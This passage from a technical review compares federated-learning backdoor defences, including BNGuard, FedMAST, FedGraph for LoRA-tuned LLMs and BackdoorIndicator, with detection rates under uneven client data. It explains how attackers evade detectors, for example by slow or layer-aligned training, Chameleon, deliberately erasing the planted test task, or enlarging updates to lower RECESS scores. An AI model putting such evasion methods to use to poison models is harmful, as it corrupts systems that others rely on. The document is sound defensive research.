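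Counting signs can reveal changes that cosine similarity hides, because cosine similarity gives more weight to parameters that change more. Suppose an honest update changes 10 parameters by 10 units each and 90 by 1 unit each. If an attacker reverses 30 of the small changes, the resulting update still has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the honest one, but their signs agree on only 70% of the parameters.

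However, signs also depend on each client's class mix. Early in training, client A raises the output biases for car, dog and horse and lowers the rest, while client B raises those for plane, bird, frog and ship and lowers the rest. Both clients are honest, but they agree on the sign for only three of the ten classes, and the cosine similarity of their bias changes is −0.41.

In later tests by other researchers, AlignIns did not reliably withstand uneven data. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) found that it kept the attack success rate below 0.3% on CIFAR-10 when the data were i.i.d. At α = 0.5, however, it caught only 31% to 35% of malicious updates and rejected 40% to 42% of honest ones, which is worse than random flagging. On CIFAR-100 at the same α, it caught at least 95.8% of malicious updates and rejected between 6.2% and 28.9% of honest ones. Abacha and colleagues suggest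 that honest updates vary more when there are a hundred classes, which makes a tight group of malicious updates easier to isolate. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) found that AlignIns rejected 52% to 65% of honest updates on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.9. Both teams compared AlignIns with their own methods and may not have tuned it well.

Zhang and colleagues add another correction before the server receives anything. Honest clients train with an extra term that pulls their internal representation of each image towards the global model's, in both direction and size. This should reduce $d_k$ itself, but every honest client has to run the modified training.

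### Looking only at the layers that disagree

FedSurrogate, the method of Abacha and colleagues, assumes that a backdoor changes some layers more than others. For each layer $\ell$, the server calculates the average cosine distance between all pairs of clients:

$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(u_i^\ell, u_j^\ell)\right)$$

It applies the same kind of clustering as FLAME, but only to the five layers with the largest $d_\ell$. It treats clients in the majority cluster as provisionally trusted and the others as suspects.

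Differing data also make layers disagree, as the output biases of clients A and B show, and Abacha and colleagues acknowledge that this step alone flags many honest clients. A further step therefore corrects both groups, using a fixed set of middle and late layers. With $\bar u$ for the average update in those layers, each client's score is

$$s_i = \cos(u_i - \bar u,\ \bar u)$$

The server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and averages each client's scores over all rounds so far. It moves trusted clients with unusually high scores to the suspect group and returns suspects with low scores to the trusted group.

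Abacha and colleagues describe high scores as a sign of honesty, which contradicts this rule. The rule might still work because of how the formula scores the distance a client moves. A client that moves one and a half times as far as the average in the same direction scores 1 before rescaling, and one that moves half as far scores −1. In the experiments, malicious clients trained for five passes over their data and honest ones for two, so the score may partly reflect longer training rather than the backdoor. An honest client with an unusually large dataset also trains for more steps, so it could get a high score too.

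If a client remains a suspect, the server replaces its five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client and includes the result in the average at 0.3 of the normal weight. A wrongly flagged client therefore keeps some influence through its other layers.

In the main tests, 4 of 20 clients were malicious, all 20 took part in every round, and α was 0.5. Each cell gives the range over three attacks, in per cent.

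| Dataset | FedSurrogate TPR | FedSurrogate FPR | FLAME TPR | FLAME FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5–100 | 1.1–1.2 | 100 | 31.9–32.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.8–100 | 1.1–1.2 | 99.8–100 | 31.4–31.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0–99.8 | 5.2–9.1 | 99.8–100 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.8–99.8 | 2.3–7.9 | 100 | 31.9 |

MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes. FLAME's FPR again follows from its minimum cluster size. With 20 clients, a cluster needs at least 11 members, so FLAME can reject at most nine. If four of those are the attackers, the other five are honest, and rejecting five of the 16 honest clients gives an FPR of 31.3%. FedSurrogate shows that a server can readmit most of these honest clients without also readmitting the attackers.

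FLAME's near-perfect TPR shows that these attacks were easy to detect even with uneven data, so the experiments are a better test of whether FedSurrogate spares honest clients than of whether it can detect a stealthy attacker. When an attack poisoned only the layers most important to the backdoor, FedSurrogate's FPR on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.4%, with a TPR of 95.5%.

The FPR also depends on a threshold, the highest score at which a suspect can return to the trusted group. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the FPR from 24.7% to 3.7% without reducing the TPR. Abacha and colleagues chose 0.4 from that experiment, in which they knew which clients were malicious. A deployed server wouldn't know this, so it couldn't choose the threshold the same way.

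### Reading the batch-normalisation record

*On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) presents an attack that needs no added trigger and a defence that detects it using the running statistics in a model's batch-normalisation layers. The attacker labels out-of-distribution images, such as handwritten digits in a task about animals and vehicles, with the target class. The attacker also trains an honest model for reference and keeps the malicious one close to it in distance and direction to evade detectors like FLAME and Multi-Krum.

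The detector BNGuard reads only the first batch-normalisation layer, which has a running mean and a running variance for each channel. For each client, the server calculates four numbers: the average and spread of the means, and the average and spread of the variances. It then uses k-means to split the clients into two clusters and discards the smaller one. The first layer responds to simple features such as edges and colours, which probably depend less on whether a client has frogs or trucks, but digits on a plain background change them a great deal.

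Xu and colleagues define TPR and FPR differently from this report, and their FPR is the share of malicious updates that the server accepts. Their results below, for CIFAR-10 with 20 of 100 clients drawn at random per round, are converted to this report's definitions.

| Detector | TPR, i.i.d. | TPR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 98.1% | 55.5% |
| FLAME | 98.8% | 35.2% |
| BNGuard | 99.4% | 96.5% |

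When the data become uneven, Multi-Krum and FLAME miss many more attackers, while BNGuard is almost unaffected. In a separate test with 20 clients, BNGuard's false positive rate was 1.1% on uneven CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on uneven CIFAR-100. Even at α = 0.1, the attack succeeded against BNGuard only 8.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with over 99% against FLAME on both.

The detector's accuracy depends heavily on which layers it uses. When Xu and colleagues used all the batch-normalisation layers on CIFAR-10 data split unevenly between clients, the detector caught 15% of malicious updates and rejected 41% of honest ones. Deeper layers respond to more complex features, which may vary more with the class mix.

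BNGuard was designed for backdoors that use OOD data, and Xu and colleagues tested it only against those. A trigger made of a few bright pixels in the corner of an ordinary photograph would change the first layer's statistics far less. The method also assumes that honest clients' images look broadly alike. A client whose photographs were all taken at night could differ from the rest in the first layer, whatever the subjects of its photographs. Because k-means always returns two clusters, BNGuard also discards honest clients in rounds with no attacker. FLAME had identified this fault in earlier methods.

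### Combining several signs

An attacker can suppress the particular sign that a detector looks for, but doing so may make another sign stronger. FedMAST, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, therefore measures 22 features of each update. They include its length, its direction, the share of the change in the output layer and the shape of the distribution of changes. The server standardises each feature within the round:

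$$z_{i,k} = \frac{x_{i,k} - \text{median}_j(x_{j,k})}{1.4826\ \text{MAD}_j(x_{j,k})}$$

MAD is the median distance from the median, and extreme clients affect it less than they affect a standard deviation. FedMAST uses the results in three main checks.

- The round check looks for features that are unusual compared with the other clients in the round.
- The pair check combines two related features as $\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$. One pair is the update's distance from the historical average and the amount of change in the last block of layers. Two moderate deviations of 2.5 then give a combined score of 3.5.
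- The history check compares the client with updates that the server accepted in earlier rounds.

The server normally rejects a client only if it fails at least two of the three checks. If each check independently flagged 5% of honest clients, rejecting clients that failed any check would give an FPR of 14.3%, while requiring two failures would give 0.7%. But real checks on the same update are not independent, and a client with unusual data may well fail all three.

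Another check is enough on its own to reject a client. It uses the singular values of a layer's update, which show how concentrated the change is in a few directions. The server gives higher scores to updates whose changes are more spread out, averages each client's scores over its successive appearances, and starts using the average after five appearances.

Different attacks triggered different checks. LGA, an attack that aligns each layer of its update with the honest direction, exceeded the thresholds of the three main checks less than 2% of the time, but the singular-value check caught 89% of its updates. The main checks caught every 3DFed update, while the singular-value check caught none. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the singular-value check, the TPR against LGA fell from 99.7% to 29.6% over the attack window.

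Their main tests used CIFAR-10 with 10 of 100 clients per round and α = 0.9. Across six attacks, FedMAST caught 92% to 100% of malicious updates and rejected 4.2% to 23.8% of honest ones, with the most false rejections against LGA. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated that attack at α = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, FedMAST rejected 24.4% to 29.4% of honest updates. Against LGA at α = 0.9, FLAME rejected 26.2% of honest updates, only slightly more than FedMAST, although FedMAST was much better at detecting malicious ones.

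The errors fell mainly on a few clients. In each run at the three lower values of α, the five worst-affected clients together had 82% to 93% of their updates rejected. At α = 0.3, the figure was 83% for these five and 19% for the other clients. Together, these rates give an overall FPR of about 24%, almost the same as at α = 0.9. Subramanian and colleagues' figures for this attack show no steady trend, although they write that stronger heterogeneity leads to more rejections.

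The five clients' class mixes don't explain the rejections either. At α = 0.3, the most common class made up 43% of their data on average, compared with 46% for all clients. The singular-value check doesn't seem to be the cause, because the FPR against LGA was slightly higher without it, at 25.0% instead of 23.0%. This is despite the check's threshold being the 85th percentile of clients' scores, which about 15% of clients normally exceed. Dataset size is a possible cause, since *Coward* found that clients with longer updates were wrongly flagged more often.

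FedMAST needs a stable identifier for each client, which may be a pseudonym. An attacker who kept returning under new names would never reach the five appearances. The main tests also started with statistics from 50 rounds without an attack. These attack-free rounds may not be essential. In a test without them, the server accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds and then rejected all 98 that followed.

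The singular-value check probably had more history to use in the LGA test than it would have under random participation. FedMAST missed every attacker in five of the 181 rounds under attack (2.8%), and the check needs a client to appear five times. This match suggests that the same attackers took part in every round. If ten of 100 clients were drawn at random each round, a client would need about 50 rounds to appear five times.

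### Language models and suspicious agreement

*FedGraph* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies passive detection to large language models. Its clients use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed. Even so, each update for a model with seven billion parameters contains almost 17 million numbers. Chen and colleagues observed that honest updates varied widely while malicious ones resembled each other, which is also FoolsGold's premise.

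FedGraph links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all the others in the graph. The server clusters clients by these numbers and discards those outside the majority cluster. Suppose four attackers are all linked to each other and six honest clients have no links. Each attacker has three links and each honest client has none, so the honest clients form the majority cluster even though their updates point in different directions.

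The method also assumes that there are at least two attackers, because a single attacker would have no links and would look the same as the honest clients. The tests had ten clients, up to four of them attackers, and every client took part in every round. The table gives averages over five attacks that make Llama 2 produce negative answers.

| Client data | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | 91.75% | 3.00% |
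| α = 100 | 98.25% | 0.67% |
| α = 10 | 98.25% | 1.00% |
| α = 0.9 | 95.50% | 2.33% |
| α = 0.5 | 93.55% | 2.83% |
| α = 0.1 | 85.25% | 5.00% |

The TPR fell from 91.75% on i.i.d. data to 85.25% at α = 0.1, and the FPR rose from 3% to 5%. The decline wasn't steady, since the detector did better at α = 100 than on i.i.d. data. Most of the loss at α = 0.1 came from one attack, Sleeper, for which the TPR was 56.25%. Without Sleeper, the average TPR would be 92.5% at α = 0.1 and 90.9% on i.i.d. data. Each attack involved only about 80 malicious updates (four attackers over 20 rounds), so small differences are weak evidence.

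Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 55.9% of the time at α = 0.1 and 72.9% at α = 100. These results also fit the finding that similar clients are easier to backdoor, although Chen and colleagues claim in their text that uneven data strengthen the attack.

### Refuted or only narrowed

Uneven client data don't remove every trace of a backdoor from the updates, so Ye and colleagues go too far when they argue that passive defences in general depend on i.i.d. data. BNGuard caught 96.5% of malicious updates in a setting where FLAME caught 35.2%, and FedSurrogate's false positive rate stayed below 10% in its main tests at α = 0.5.

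But each method gives up some generality in return, and the tests cover different conditions.

| Method | Least even data tested | Clients in each round | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoBa | 20 single-class shards per client | 10 of 50 | Clients differ in their labels |
| FedSurrogate | α = 0.5 | All 20 | The backdoor stands out in a few layers |
| BNGuard | α = 0.1 | All 20 | The attacker trains on OOD data |
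| FedMAST | α = 0.3 | 10 of 100 | Clients keep stable identifiers |
| FedGraph | α = 0.1 | All 10 | Several attackers share an aim |

BNGuard's results at α = 0.1 don't apply to an ordinary pixel trigger, and FedGraph's don't apply to a lone attacker. FedMAST's tests come closest to the conditions in which the older detectors failed, because they combine very uneven data with a small sample of clients and aren't limited to one kind of trigger. FedMAST also has the clearest drawback, since it rejected about a quarter of honest updates under the LGA attack.

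None of these experiments repeats the test that most clearly showed the weakness of FLAME and Multi-Krum, in which the attacker trained more slowly than honest clients. The attackers in the FedSurrogate tests trained for more passes than honest clients. The LGA attackers in the FedMAST tests trained for 12 passes at a learning rate of 0.05, while honest clients trained for one to three passes at no more than 0.005. These attackers disguised their updates in other ways, but the defences remain largely untested against a small malicious shift at α = 0.3.

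The evidence therefore narrows the claim about passive detection to detectors that compare whole updates by distance or angle. A server that knows something about the likely attack, or can identify returning clients, may do considerably better. None of these papers includes a proactive detector among its baselines, so it is unknown whether such a server would also do better than one that plants its own task in the model.

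## How does a task planted by the server expose a backdoor?

In BackdoorIndicator, Li and Dai have the server plant a small extra task in the global model before each broadcast. An honest client's training should erase most of this task, but training on a backdoor should preserve part of it. The server tests every returned model on the planted task and rejects those that still perform it too well.

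### Two backdoors with one target label

The idea came from an experiment on a single model, with no clients. Li and Dai trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 and planted two backdoors in turn, both with the same target label. Backdoor A's trigger was a car in front of a vertically striped wall, and backdoor B's was a pixel pattern. After the model had learned backdoor A, they removed A's examples from the training data. In one run they replaced them with B's examples, and in another they continued training on clean images alone.

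In the first measurements, A faded with or without B in the training data, so B seemed to make little difference. This happened because the running means and variances in batch normalisation had followed the new training data and no longer suited images with A's trigger. Li and Dai then restored the values saved just before the switch and measured again. This time, A still worked well if the training data included B, but faded quickly if it didn't. This is the coexistence effect, in which a later backdoor helps an earlier one with the same target label to survive.

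Li and Dai attribute the effect to triggered images being out-of-distribution for the target class. A horse with bright pixels in one corner looks nothing like an airplane, so a backdoored network has to learn a separate rule that sends such inputs to "airplane". Honest training reinforces only the ordinary rule for pictures of airplanes, and the separate rule decays. A second backdoor with the same target reinforces the separate rule, even though its trigger is different.

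The arithmetic of the output layer makes this plausible. Write $h(x)$ for the values that enter this layer when the network processes input $x$. One training step on an example $x$ with label $c$ changes the layer's weights so that the score for $c$ on another input $x'$ rises by

$$\eta\,(1-p_c)\; h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_c$ is the probability that the model already gave to $c$ on $x$. Suppose $h$ has two entries, one that responds to airplane shapes and one that responds to unfamiliar content. An image with A's trigger gives (0, 3), one with B's trigger gives (0, 4), and an ordinary airplane gives (5, 0.2). If the model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.2 on the image with B's trigger, a step on that image raises A's score by $0.8 \times 12\eta = 9.6\eta$. If it gives the ordinary airplane 0.98, a step on that raises A's score by only $0.02 \times 0.6\eta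 = 0.012\eta$. Images with other labels lower A's score slightly, and there are many of them, so without B the backdoor fades.

The numbers are invented, and a real network also changes its earlier layers. Li and Dai leave a theory of the effect to future research. They warn in a footnote that their observation comes from one example and may not hold for every pair of backdoors. Their experiment has no run in which B has a different target label, so it can't show that the shared label causes the effect. The method works only if the effect holds between the server's task and whatever backdoor an unknown attacker chooses, which has to be tested against many attacks.

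### Planting the task and testing for it

The server knows neither the attacker's trigger nor the target label. Because any trigger makes an input out-of-distribution (OOD) for the target class, the server builds its planting set from OOD images whose true classes don't occur in the main task. To cover every possible target, it labels each image with a random class from the main task. One picture of an apple might be labelled "frog" and another "truck", so the network can learn the task only by memorising individual images.

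In the main experiments, the planting set had 800 images. Li and Dai took them from CIFAR-100 when the main task was CIFAR-10, and from CIFAR-10 when the main task was CIFAR-100 or EMNIST. Each round has six steps.

1. The server saves the running means and variances in the global model's batch-normalisation layers.
2. It trains the global model $w_t$ on the planting set for 200 steps. With $L_{\text{plant}}$ for the cross-entropy error on the planting set, it minimises

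$$L(w) = L_{\text{plant}}(w) + \lambda \lVert w - w_t \rVert_2$$

3. It saves the new running values, puts the old ones back and broadcasts the model.
4. The clients train on their own data as usual and return their models.
5. In each returned model, the server swaps in the running values from step 3. It then measures accuracy on the planting set separately for each of the assigned labels.
6. If the highest of these accuracies reaches a threshold, the server rejects the update and takes that label to be the attacker's target. It averages the accepted updates and adds them to the model it broadcast.

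The second term of the loss penalises changes to the global model, so that planting the task does not damage what the model has already learned. The server never removes the planted task. Honest training gradually weakens it, and the server plants it again in the next round.

Suppose the main task is CIFAR-10, each label has exactly 80 planting images, and two clients return their models. These accuracies are invented.

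| Assigned label | Honest client | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 51.3% | 97.5% |
| Car | 37.5% | 15.0% |
| Bird | 65.0% | 26.3% |
| Cat | 75.0% | 31.3% |
| Deer | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Dog | 60.0% | 23.8% |
| Frog | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| Horse | 41.3% | 11.3% |
| Ship | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| Truck | 48.8% | 17.5% |
| All labels | 54.8% | 29.0% |

The threshold for CIFAR-10 is 95%. The honest client's highest accuracy on any label is 75%, so the server accepts its update. The malicious client's model classifies 78 of the 80 "plane" images correctly (97.5%), so the server rejects its update and identifies "plane" as the target. Overall accuracy would have been misleading here, because the backdoor preserved the planted task only for images labelled "plane" and made the model classify many of the others as "plane".

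Li and Dai also use a threshold of 95% for EMNIST, but 85% for CIFAR-100, because the planted task fades faster when there are more classes. With 800 images and a hundred labels, each label has about eight images, so meeting the 85% threshold typically means getting seven out of eight right. Li and Dai do not describe how a server could choose the threshold for a new task without knowing which clients are malicious.

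### Why the server swaps the running values twice

The swap before the broadcast protects main-task accuracy, which Li and Dai measured on CIFAR-10 after planting. With handwritten characters as the planting set, accuracy was 72.7% without the swap and 87.0% with it. With random noise, the figures were 69.6% and 85.2%. When the planting images came from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10, the swap made almost no difference (84.3% against 84.8%).

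The swap before the test is needed because a client's training quickly replaces the running values. Under a common software setting, each training batch contributes a tenth of the new running mean and the old mean contributes the rest, so after 16 batches of the client's own photographs, only about 19% of the starting value is left. Without the swap, an attacker's model could misclassify the planting images just because its running values had changed, and be mistaken for a model that had lost the task through honest training.

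Li and colleagues' method plants a different task, and they found the same problem with it. Without the swap, honest clients' accuracy on the planted task dropped too, and honest fine-tuning became hard to tell from backdoor training.

### The best case and the average case

Li and Dai's main tests on CIFAR-10 used α = 0.2 and one attacker in every round. BackdoorIndicator performed best against a vanilla attack that used a pixel-pattern trigger and began at round 1,200. Over 250 rounds, it caught 248 of the 250 malicious updates (99.2%) and rejected about 340 of the 2,250 honest ones (15.0%). The attack success rate was 15.5%, compared with 78.3% without a defence.

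This combination of training method, trigger and starting round has the highest TPR and the lowest FPR of all 48. Averaged over the 48, the TPR was 72.4% and the FPR 24.1%. The table gives the TPR and then the FPR, in per cent, averaged over the four triggers.

| Attack | Starts at round 400 | Round 800 | Round 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 73.7 / 28.7 | 84.1 / 22.7 | 85.7 / 21.8 |
| PGD (norm-limited) | 75.3 / 29.7 | 73.2 / 23.9 | 80.7 / 20.4 |
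| Neurotoxin | 62.6 / 30.9 | 72.8 / 22.5 | 80.5 / 20.6 |
| Chameleon | 43.0 / 26.0 | 64.2 / 22.0 | 73.0 / 20.3 |

These averages are still far better than those of the passive detectors in the same tests. FoolsGold, the only passive detector to catch many malicious updates, also rejected 43% to 54% of honest ones.

BackdoorIndicator is weakest against early attacks. Updates are larger when the model is far from converged, so even a malicious client's training probably overwrites more of the planted task. The false positive rate is also higher early on. Li and Dai attribute the later drop to honest updates becoming smaller and closer together. That would help a detector that compares updates, but BackdoorIndicator doesn't compare them. Smaller updates should leave more of the planted task intact, which would cause more false alarms. Honest clients must therefore be reaching high accuracy on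 the planting set for some reason other than incomplete forgetting.

Chameleon is the hardest attack to detect on CIFAR-10. It trains the network to produce similar internal values for triggered and ordinary images. The network may therefore process triggered images less like OOD inputs, which would weaken the coexistence effect. When Chameleon started at round 400 with a semantic trigger, the server rejected 16.8% of malicious updates and 24.6% of honest ones, which is worse than flagging updates at random.

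The weakness may be specific to that dataset. BackdoorIndicator caught 79% to 100% of Chameleon updates on CIFAR-100, depending on the trigger, and 98% on EMNIST. Across all the attacks tested, the TPR was at least 77% on CIFAR-100 and 92% on EMNIST. The FPR on EMNIST was between 32% and 37%.

### Low attack success despite missed updates

Li and Dai claim that BackdoorIndicator had the lowest attack success rate in every setting of the main tests. Their figures support this in 45 of the 48 cases, and in the other three the attack began at round 400. The highest attack success rate with BackdoorIndicator was 34.2%, even though the server often accepted dozens of malicious updates. When Neurotoxin with a blended trigger started at round 400, the server accepted 56% of its updates, but the attack succeeded only 26.1% of the time, compared with 78.9% without a defence.

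Li and Dai suggest that backdoors are hard to plant early because honest updates work against them. Another possible reason is that the server damages the backdoor when it plants its own task. With ten classes, about nine-tenths of the server's planting set trains the network to assign unfamiliar images labels other than the attacker's.

One of the Chameleon tests fits this second explanation. With an edge-case trigger and a start at round 400, the server rejected 28.0% of malicious updates and 27.5% of honest ones. The attacker's average weight therefore stayed at about a tenth, as it would have been with no defence, but the attack success rate fell from 40.6% to 11.8%. The test with the semantic trigger doesn't support the explanation, because the success rate hardly changed (20.6% to 19.6%). Li and Dai don't report a run that planted the task but rejected no updates, which would separate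 the two effects.

### Slow attackers and uneven data

BackdoorIndicator works best against the slow attackers that evade FLAME and Multi-Krum, because slow training preserves more of the planted task. The table gives its TPR, FPR and attack success rate on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the pixel-pattern attack that began at round 1,200.

| Attacker's learning rate | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
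| 0.01 | 98.0 / 19.7 / 11.5 | 99.2 / 9.9 / 10.7 | 100.0 / 9.5 / 9.6 |
| 0.025 | 99.2 / 15.0 / 15.5 | 89.6 / 13.1 / 23.3 | 92.4 / 6.6 / 13.3 |
| 0.04 | 96.0 / 21.2 / 18.6 | 87.6 / 19.5 / 34.1 | 90.0 / 19.4 / 47.6 |
| 0.055 | 97.6 / 21.2 / 9.6 | 87.2 / 21.2 / 26.3 | 89.6 / 18.6 / 56.2 |

BackdoorIndicator's TPR stays between 87% and 100%, varying much less than FLAME's in the same twelve settings, and is at least 96% on the least even data. In Li and colleagues' own tests, however, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.3 reduced BackdoorIndicator's TPR from 97.5% to 93% on CIFAR-10, from 99% to 96% on EMNIST and from 95% to 76% on CIFAR-100, where FLAME's fell almost to zero.

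A TPR of 90% does not always stop the attack. At α = 0.9 and the highest learning rate, the server accepted about 26 of the 250 malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 56.2% of the time. At a learning rate of 0.025, it accepted 19 and the attack succeeded 13.3% of the time, so each accepted update probably did more harm at the higher learning rate. Li and colleagues report a worse failure of BackdoorIndicator at the same α, against Neurotoxin with a faint blended trigger on CIFAR-10. It caught 52.5% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 79.1% of the time.

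Fast training also erases more of the planted task. On CIFAR-100, raising the attacker's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the TPR from at least 99% to between 85% and 88%, whatever the value of α. An attacker who knows about the test can use this to erase the planted task on purpose. At the 0.05 rate, FLAME caught every malicious update, and the attack succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 6% to 14% under BackdoorIndicator. Since the two methods fail against opposite kinds of attacker, a server might gain from using both. Li and Dai propose replacing FLAME's clustering step with their test and keeping its clipping and noise, but they didn't try this combination.

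### Testing each client alone

The verdict on a client depends only on its own returned model, the planting set, the saved running values and the threshold. If nine of ten clients were malicious, the server would still run the same test on the tenth and accept it if its model's accuracy was low enough. The server also doesn't have to form a cluster of a minimum size or reject a fixed number of updates, so it can accept all ten clients in a round with no attacker.

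Li and Dai tested this on CIFAR-10 with two, four and six malicious clients among the ten in each round, stopping after 360 malicious updates. BackdoorIndicator caught 97.2%, 95.8% and 93.8% of the malicious updates, respectively, and the attack success rate was at most 14.7%. It also caught 98.6% of malicious updates from a distributed attack with four malicious clients per round, and 98.3% from 3DFed with two.

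Li and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator with up to 70% of clients malicious. When the attackers shared a target, it caught at least 98.2% of their updates at every proportion tested. When they used different triggers and targets, the share of malicious updates it caught fell from 97.8% with 30% of clients malicious to 81.3% with 70%.

The clients still affect one another through the global model. If seven of ten clients are malicious, at most three honest updates remain, so a single missed malicious update makes up at least a quarter of an equal-weight average. The next broadcast then contains part of the backdoor. Li and colleagues attribute the higher attack success rate with 70% malicious clients to such missed updates. They add that the planted task might then help preserve the attacker's backdoor, since each can help the other persist.

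### The cost to the main task

Planting a task with random labels in every round could lower the model's accuracy on its main task. In the 48 tests on CIFAR-10, that accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower with BackdoorIndicator than without a defence. The differences ranged from 3.4 points lower to 3.0 points higher, so they look mostly like ordinary variation between runs.

The penalty on moving the global model is essential to this result. Li and Dai varied its weight λ and repeated each test five times, with 100 rounds of poisoning. The table gives the means.

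| λ | TPR | FPR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 20.7% | 76.1% |
| 0.01 | 96.3% | 19.3% | 81.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.6% | 22.4% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 18.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.3 | 97.0% | 14.9% | 86.0% |

Without the penalty, the model gradually lost its ability to do the main task, and accuracy varied widely between runs (standard deviation 8.2 points). A weight of 0.3 gave better averages than the default of 0.1 on all three measures, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

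Planting the task takes little computation. Ten training steps on the planting set gave a TPR of 95.0% and an FPR of 16.0%, so the default of 200 seems unnecessary. The server also doesn't need many images or images from a particular source, although their number and source affect how often it flags honest clients. The choice of network may matter too. With the default settings on CIFAR-10, the FPR was 10.5% for VGG16 and 38.0% for ResNet-34, while the TPR was above 91% for both.

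### Sending out an altered aggregate

In *A Proactive Defense Against Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use a proactive test against attackers who want to ruin the model's overall accuracy. According to Li and colleagues, the server broadcasts a rescaled, slightly perturbed version of the aggregated gradient, which makes honest and malicious replies differ more in direction.

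Five of the seven researchers had already worked on a similar method, RECESS. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, have the server prepare a separate test for each client. It takes the client's last gradient, scales it to length 1 and adds noise to some of its entries, keeping the direction close to the original. It sends the result $t_i$ to the client as if it were the aggregate. The client applies it, trains and returns a new gradient $r_i$, and the server calculates an abnormality score:

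$$a_i = -\frac{\cos(t_i, r_i)}{\lVert r_i \rVert}$$

An honest client keeps moving towards parameters that suit its data, so its reply should point roughly the same way as the test gradient and receive a negative score. An attacker who calculates each update to oppose the aggregate should change direction more sharply. The server adjusts a trust score for each client over many rounds, gives more weight to trusted clients, and excludes any client whose trust score reaches zero. When an attacker who could see the honest gradients tailored the attack to the defence, the final model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.4% with RECESS, 46.4% with FLTrust and 29.2% with Multi-Krum.

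Yan and colleagues intend the formula to score longer replies as more abnormal, but it does so only when the cosine is positive. When the cosine is −0.5, a reply of length 2 scores 0.25 and a reply of length 10 scores only 0.05, so an attacker could lower the score by enlarging the update.

RECESS shares FLDetector's weakness against backdoors, because an attacker who trains normally on a fixed set of honest and triggered images should send replies that look as consistent as an honest client's. Li and colleagues object that the 2025 method also compares gradients, which uneven data can distort. This objection applies less strongly to RECESS, which compares each reply with the client's own previous gradient instead of with other clients' gradients. But an honest client with few examples may still seem inconsistent because its gradients are noisy.

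## Why do out-of-distribution data cause false alarms?

In Li and Dai's main tests on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator rejected about a quarter of honest updates, although honest training should erase the planted task. Li and colleagues trace these false alarms to the out-of-distribution (OOD) images that the server uses to plant the task and test for it. They use the term "OOD prediction bias" for neural networks' tendency to assign such images to a few classes, often with high confidence. An honest client's model can therefore correctly classify nearly all the images that share a particular label, even if it has kept none of the planted task.

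The server can't avoid the problem by planting ordinary images, because it has none of the clients' data and the test depends on the planted images being OOD, as triggered images are. Random labels on ordinary photographs of frogs and trucks would also conflict with the labels honest clients train the model on.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a common type of network becomes almost certain about nearly any input that is extreme enough. The networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score that the network gives to class $k$. If the input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\beta$, then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ whose probability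 approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\beta\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\beta x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\beta x)}} = 1$$

The proof has three steps.

1. As long as the same units output zero, the network is just a linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The space of inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $a$.
2. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. A line going outwards must eventually enter a last region and stay there.
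3. In that region, every class's score changes at a constant rate along the line. The score with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead, and the exponentials turn a large lead into a probability near 1.

For example, suppose there are two classes, and in the last region their scores are $0.5\beta$ for "frog" and $0.2\beta + 1$ for "ship". At $\beta = 1$ the network gives "ship" a probability of 67%. At $\beta = 10$ it gives "frog" 88%, and at $\beta = 30$ more than 99.9%, without any evidence that such inputs are frogs.

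The proof requires that no two classes have identical rates in the region, which is almost certain in a trained network. It covers convolutional and residual layers, and batch normalisation is also linear once its running values are fixed, so the result applies to ResNet-18.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, which can't be scaled up indefinitely because their pixel values have a maximum. They therefore measured confidence on actual images and found that it was often, but not always, high on OOD ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave its top class an average probability of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 76.4% on CIFAR-100 images and 82.5% on smoothed noise. A network trained on the MNIST digits averaged only 46.3% on noise.

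High confidence is also not enough to cause a false alarm, because BackdoorIndicator's test counts only which class has the highest probability. If a network confidently classified one apple as a frog and the next as a truck, with no preference among the ten classes, about 10% of its predictions would match any given label. To cross the threshold, it has to send most of the planting set to the same class.

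### How a client's commonest class can take over

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) suggests why this might happen. It reports that as inputs get further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, which is often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input.

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that best guess can be calculated. If a share $q_c$ of the training examples has label $c$, a network that gives the same probabilities $p_c$ to every input has an average error of

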